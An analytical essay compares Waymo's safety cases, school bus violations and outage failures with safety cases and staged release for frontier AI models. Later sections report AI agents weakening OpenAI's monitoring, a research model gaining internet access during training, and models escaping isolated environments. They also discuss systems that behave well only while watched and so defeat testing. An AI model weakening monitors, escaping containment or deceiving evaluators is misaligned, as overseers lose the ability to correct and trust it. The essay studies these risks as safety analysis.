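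In this case the car was behaving correctly until a person overruled it. Correcting how the software ranks a bus against an obstruction could not have prevented that. Remote assistance also handles enough requests for rare human errors to add up. At the rate Waymo's California cars stop for help, one wrong answer in a thousand would mean about 160 wrong answers in three months in that state alone. Most would probably be harmless, but a safety case that relies on people for the hardest situations needs a measure of how often those people are wrong. One obvious precaution would be to keep the car waiting whenever the agent's answer about a stop arm conflicts with what the car's cameras detect.

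In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

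NHTSA's statement shows that violations continued after the repair, but not how much the repair helped. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week in autumn 2025, so it covered fewer than 20 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair. It has driven more than 200 million since. Although most incidents came after the repair, the rate per mile could have fallen by 90 percent or hardly at all. Outsiders cannot calculate the change because the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo's reply is also hard to assess. Eight months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a city without cameras on its buses will miss most violations.

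### Does a good average excuse a known fault?

In January, Waymo answered questions about the latest school bus violation by pointing out that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a safe driver has no right to ignore school bus laws. He argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. If it cannot meet that standard, the company should remove the situation from the operational design domain until it can. He also disputes Waymo's account of the fault, because in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed.

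By a crude estimate, Waymo's cars in Austin fail to stop for school buses two or three times as often per mile as local drivers. Koopman estimates that they are about ten times worse, based on 24 violations by some 200 Waymos, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 for local drivers. His comparison doesn't adjust for mileage. NHTSA's figures from October 2025 work out at about 1,000 miles per Waymo per week, roughly four or five times what a typical private car covers.

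He also reports a district police official's figure that about 98 percent of drivers cited in the first semester were not cited again. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet that drives thousands of times as far as one person will have repeat violations even at a low rate. But if every car can learn from the experience of the others, as Waymo says, the fleet should need fewer warnings than a person does.

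Waymo's own framework supports Koopman on the main point. It requires criteria for single events because averages can conceal them, and it counts breaking traffic law as a risk in its own right. The Safety Board nonetheless considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on a recall. This comparison helps estimate the danger, but it does not justify continuing to take a risk the company knows how to avoid.

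Waymo's overall record does count against the district's remedy. Taking the cars off the road twice a day would push some riders into human-driven cars, which crash more often. However, Koopman also suggests narrower measures, such as treating every stopped school bus as though it were loading, or using the district's bus-tracking app to keep away from buses. These would preserve most of the safety benefit. During its construction-zone recall, Waymo limited freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA, and it could have adopted a similarly narrow restriction around school buses.

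The episode also exposes a weakness in the readiness reviews. Any driver's manual covers stopped school buses, yet a release that made the cars worse at handling them passed review. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks how anyone can trust a company's word that a fault is fixed when it has been wrong about this before. Waymo could respond by letting school districts watch it test each repair against their own buses, lights and stop arms.

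### From cars to AI models

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA safety adviser, argued that it is hard to predict how AI will fail, whether it drives a car or writes text, because it relies on statistical patterns and does not understand the situation. One of her examples is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason. She also warned that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes, and that AI needs maintenance as the world around it changes.

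The school bus fault supports her view, with one qualification. School buses were an obvious hazard to list in advance, but people did not foresee that a change to the prediction software would make the cars drive past them. Developers of AI models can likewise list dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but an update meant to improve one ability may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A safety case therefore requires developers to test for familiar dangers again after every significant change, as well as search for new dangers.

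Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for the most capable models in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Each case would set out its scope, safety objective, argument and evidence. A companion proposal by Arthur Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), works through the risk of cyberattacks. The developer first identifies how an attacker could use the model to cause serious harm, then designs proxy tasks to test for the abilities each attack requires. If the model fails these tasks even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities, the developer can argue that the model is too weak to pose an unacceptable risk.

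That argument works only until the model passes the tests. After that, the developer has to show that its safeguards work, which is much harder because attackers will keep looking for ways around them. Waymo doesn't have this problem with crashes, which don't adapt to its defences.

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argued in 2026 that such proposals miss important lessons from older safety engineering. Waymo's framework illustrates some of what that tradition offers. While still designing the system, its engineers begin tracing how a hazard could lead to harm and looking for places to interrupt the sequence. A test of a finished model's capabilities covers only part of that sequence. It does not show, for example, whether a warning would reach someone with the authority to stop the model.

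OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. These steps resemble Waymo's progress from employees to the public, but a model's stated use is much harder to define. Waymo's case covers a driverless taxi service and leaves out its testing with specialists at the wheel. An AI developer can limit who may use a model and which tools it can reach, but the model can still be used for a very wide range of tasks. The developer's case also has to cover testing, because one written only for public release would have come too late for an incident at OpenAI in September 2026. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days from 20 September after a research model gained limited internet access.

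Safety thresholds are also hard to set. Waymo can ask whether its software avoids a collision at least as well as an attentive driver would. A cyber test can show whether an AI model completes a task, but someone still has to decide how much that ability increases the risk of a real attack. Without that judgment, even a precise test score gives only a rough idea of safety. Waymo has not fully solved the problem either, since it does not publish all the targets and results behind its decisions.

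Self-driving car companies and AI developers can both gather evidence once a system is in use. Waymo owns and monitors its cars, and it installed the school bus fix in 12 days. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also study the model's behaviour and change it quickly, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Waiting for evidence from operation is not acceptable for the worst harms, so the safety case has to rely more on tests and safeguards. Those tests are less reliable if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

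Outside reviewers can check how a system behaves as well as read its safety case. In Austin, the school district's cameras recorded violations after Waymo had declared the problem fixed, and the district could count them without the company's permission. An auditor of an AI model would need similar access to records of what the model did, including records that the developer had not selected and the model could not alter.

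## Does the lesson carry over to general-purpose AI?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Some Waymo cars stopped at intersections or in the middle of them, and other drivers had to swerve around the cars. One resident saw five crowding the intersection outside his apartment, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. The outage led two people who fear advanced AI to argue about whether a stalled taxi fleet is any warning of its dangers.

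### A precaution that failed at scale

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many lights out, the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to give the cars more information about regional outages so that they would cross more decisively.

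Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars got into difficulty, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith asks a related question: what does a driverless car do while it waits for help? It could keep moving safely, come to a safe stop, or pause where it is. Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop.

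A staged rollout is poor at revealing this kind of failure. Suppose a thousand cars each need one minute of help during a day. One person working round the clock can keep up if the requests come at random times, but if they all come at once, the last car waits nearly 17 hours. Waymo would not have seen the problem with a small fleet, or with a large one on an ordinary day. San Francisco's fire and transport officials had flagged dozens of single stalls before California approved paid driverless service in 2023, but somebody would have had to work out from those what a citywide failure would look like.

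Zvi Mowshowitz thought critics had exaggerated the episode. He said Waymo recognised the outage, followed a policy it had set in advance, and suspended service to avoid slowing traffic. His account is more favourable to Waymo than the company's own, in which it acknowledged that its delays contributed to the congestion. Holly Elmore of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI, objected that he was missing the point. According to Mowshowitz, she was concerned with everything that could go wrong with self-driving cars but had not yet happened on the road.

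### Second chances

Mowshowitz replied that a self-driving car is a normal technology, and that people can recover when it fails. He argues that the damage would be limited even if every Waymo suddenly accelerated and crashed, but that a failure of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, could kill everyone or leave nobody able to correct it. Its developers would have to prevent this on the first try, in conditions unlike any they had tested, and possibly against a system more intelligent than they are. He wants people who argue for AI safety to stop using comparisons that ignore this difference.

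He is right about the fleet, although such a failure would be "recoverable" for society, not for the people in front of 4,000 accelerating cars. He is less convincing when he says that only a finite number of things can go wrong with self-driving cars, so engineers can list them all and program a response to each. Waymo had responses ready for dark traffic lights and stopped school buses, but the first failed when combined with a queue of requests, and the second with a change to the prediction software. Elmore's worry about unseen failures therefore applies even to cars.

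Recovery from the outage was easy for reasons that may not hold for general-purpose AI. People could see the stalled cars, Waymo could direct them to pull over, and the harm ended once they were out of the way. A general-purpose model might fail without anyone noticing, or copy itself to computers its developer does not control.

Most failures of general-purpose AI so far have been recoverable, including the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Developers can learn from such failures at each step of deployment, as Waymo did. The method stops working at the first step where the worst failure would leave nobody able to learn from it. The size of a car fleet and the streets it uses put a rough limit on the worst case. Developers of general-purpose AI have no comparable way to tell how close they are to that step.

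### Trust earned in small tasks

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a powerful AI system would face real tests before the stakes became enormous. Organisations don't give important decisions to a system until it has performed reliably where mistakes do little harm, and one that misreads its instructions will fail there. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gives it more power. Waymo's staged rollout followed the same principle.

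Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an AI system might only pretend to behave, but call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that a deceptive system would have to beat several defences. Its developers can examine its internal workings, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Even a system that passed every test would face limited permissions, human approval for important decisions, and computer networks hardened against attack. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that controlling AI without first making its aims match those of its developers does not seem "particularly hard".

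The argument is weakest for a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. Waymo's mileage is informative because a car brakes for a cyclist whether or not an engineer is studying that trip. If a system's behaviour depends on being observed, even a long record of good behaviour is no evidence of how it behaves unobserved. Testing can even increase the proportion of deceptive systems. Suppose that of 100 candidate systems, 45 are reliable, 50 are clumsy and 5 are deceptive. Tests on minor tasks eliminate the clumsy ones, so the deceptive share doubles to 10 percent, and more tests of the same kind will not reduce it.

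Narayanan and Kapoor's other defences could still catch the deceptive five, since examining a model's internal workings does not depend on its good behaviour. OpenAI detected the two cases it described in October in which agents had weakened its monitoring, which supports these defences, but nobody can count the cases that a monitor missed. The limits on permissions are also less independent of a system's behaviour than they look, because they loosen as it builds a good record. A system that deceived patiently would gain most from this.

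Their position in November 2026 relies less on earned trust. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. They treat alignment as only one of many defences. They argue that the most neglected is resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay describes as improving society's ability to deal with unexpected developments. They also criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars despite their better safety record.

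Resilience protects against a deceptive system better than a clean record does, because a well-defended network resists attack whatever the attacker's motives. It could also keep some failures from becoming disasters. But it cannot help after a failure that nobody survives, so Mowshowitz's objection still applies to the worst cases.

### Laboratory or field?

How much time society has to prepare depends partly on how AI gains its abilities. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman contrasts AlphaZero's few hours of self-play with Waymo's years of trials on the road. He recalls Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, waking the neighbours. Engineers rarely think to simulate such behaviour. Newman asks which other abilities need slow real-world trials and which ones AI could develop in a laboratory.

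Driving needs such trials because almost every attempt has to succeed. Andrej Karpathy, who spent five years working on self-driving at Tesla, had a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, according to an interview in Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*. Waymo took another six years to open a driverless service to the general public. Karpathy calls the work during those years a "march of nines", from 90 percent reliability to 99 percent, then 99.9 percent, and so on.

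In mathematics, a proof found on the thousandth try is as good as one found on the first, failed attempts hurt nobody, and a computer can check the result. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Credit for the method is in dispute, but the proof passed a computer check. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

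These results support *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that AI can far outperform people in fields where human limits had looked like natural ones. Besides theorem proving, it cites protein structure prediction, where human methods levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they always treated games such as chess as exceptions, and that finding a proof is different from changing how a hospital works. Both points are fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor would now have to treat much of research mathematics as an exception too.

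Software falls between mathematics and driving in how quickly results can be checked. A computer can quickly check whether code runs and passes its tests, and AI has advanced fast at writing code. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote about 90 percent of its own code. It takes longer to learn whether a program does what its users need. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

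Hacking is more like mathematics than driving. An attack on software either works or fails, and an agent can try thousands of times on a private copy without harming anyone. A developer can therefore produce a dangerous ability quickly in the laboratory, while evidence about how people will use it accumulates only as they use it. Waymo's cars, by contrast, became more capable and built up their safety record largely by driving the same miles. The feedback loop that slowed driverless cars offers much less protection against abilities such as hacking.

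### What would a geofence be?

A geofence works because a car's position is easy to measure and approved streets are physically separate from unapproved ones. Harmful requests to a general-purpose model are harder to separate from legitimate ones. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Restricting a model by topic will therefore block some legitimate uses and allow some harmful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in filters that catch fraudulent email before anyone reads it.

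Limits on what a model can access are closer to a geofence. A company can give an agent access to only the files, accounts and websites its task requires. A geofence can fail, as when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway in October 2025, but a Waymo does not look for ways to cross it. A model that is good at hacking might find a way past its limits, because software enforces those too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that isolated computing environments alone failed to contain highly capable models in a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

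In April 2026 Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations and asked them to use the model to secure their software. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws but could not establish how much it helped in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

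Anthropic's two steps resemble Waymo's move from invited riders to the public, but the first step provides weaker evidence about the second. Waymo's invited riders in Dallas travelled through the same traffic as later customers, so their trips helped show how the cars would cope. Anthropic's early users were organisations with software to defend, and their good conduct is little evidence of what a criminal would do. General release therefore had to depend on the new safeguards. Testers could attack these beforehand, but the safeguards still had to assess requests by their content.

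Unlike Waymo's stages, the restricted stage was also meant to give defenders time to repair their software before similar abilities spread. Two months was probably too short, because flaws appear to be harder to fix than to find. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

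OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for each stage: isolated environments for research models, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment when the public does. An employee who rides in a Waymo faces much the same danger as a later customer, but an employee who gives a model access to the company's code may also give it a chance to alter the systems that train or monitor its successors. In that respect, staff use of a model could be more dangerous than public release.

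### Harm before release

A model can also cause trouble before staff begin to use it. The model whose internet access led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026 was still in research. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in AI as Normal Technology that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Their claim fits self-driving cars, since a prototype in a locked garage endangers nobody and a mistake in Waymo's driving simulator cannot put a car on a real street. In reinforcement learning, however, a model learns by acting and receiving rewards for success, and its actions may include running code and using other software. If the model's isolated environment has a flaw, the model may be able to reach the internet.

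Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model with internet access is already deployed in the sense that matters, and that controlling access is what they recommend. If so, deployment can begin by accident during training, which makes it much harder to follow their advice to worry less about how fast capabilities develop and concentrate on deployment.

OpenAI had begun to slow development before the September incident. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as reasons for caution the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.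 It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the company did not yet regard its documents as meeting that standard.

By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent issuing one command a second could issue 35 more in that time, in addition to any it had issued before someone noticed a problem. A 35-second wait is a minor delay for a car at a dark traffic light, but it could be long enough for an agent inside someone else's network to copy a password or delete a file.

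Cars can also do harm before release, once testing moves onto public roads, as Uber's fatal crash in Tempe showed. California's permits cover this testing as well as the later stages. By contrast, OpenAI itself wrote the requirements it described for its training runs.
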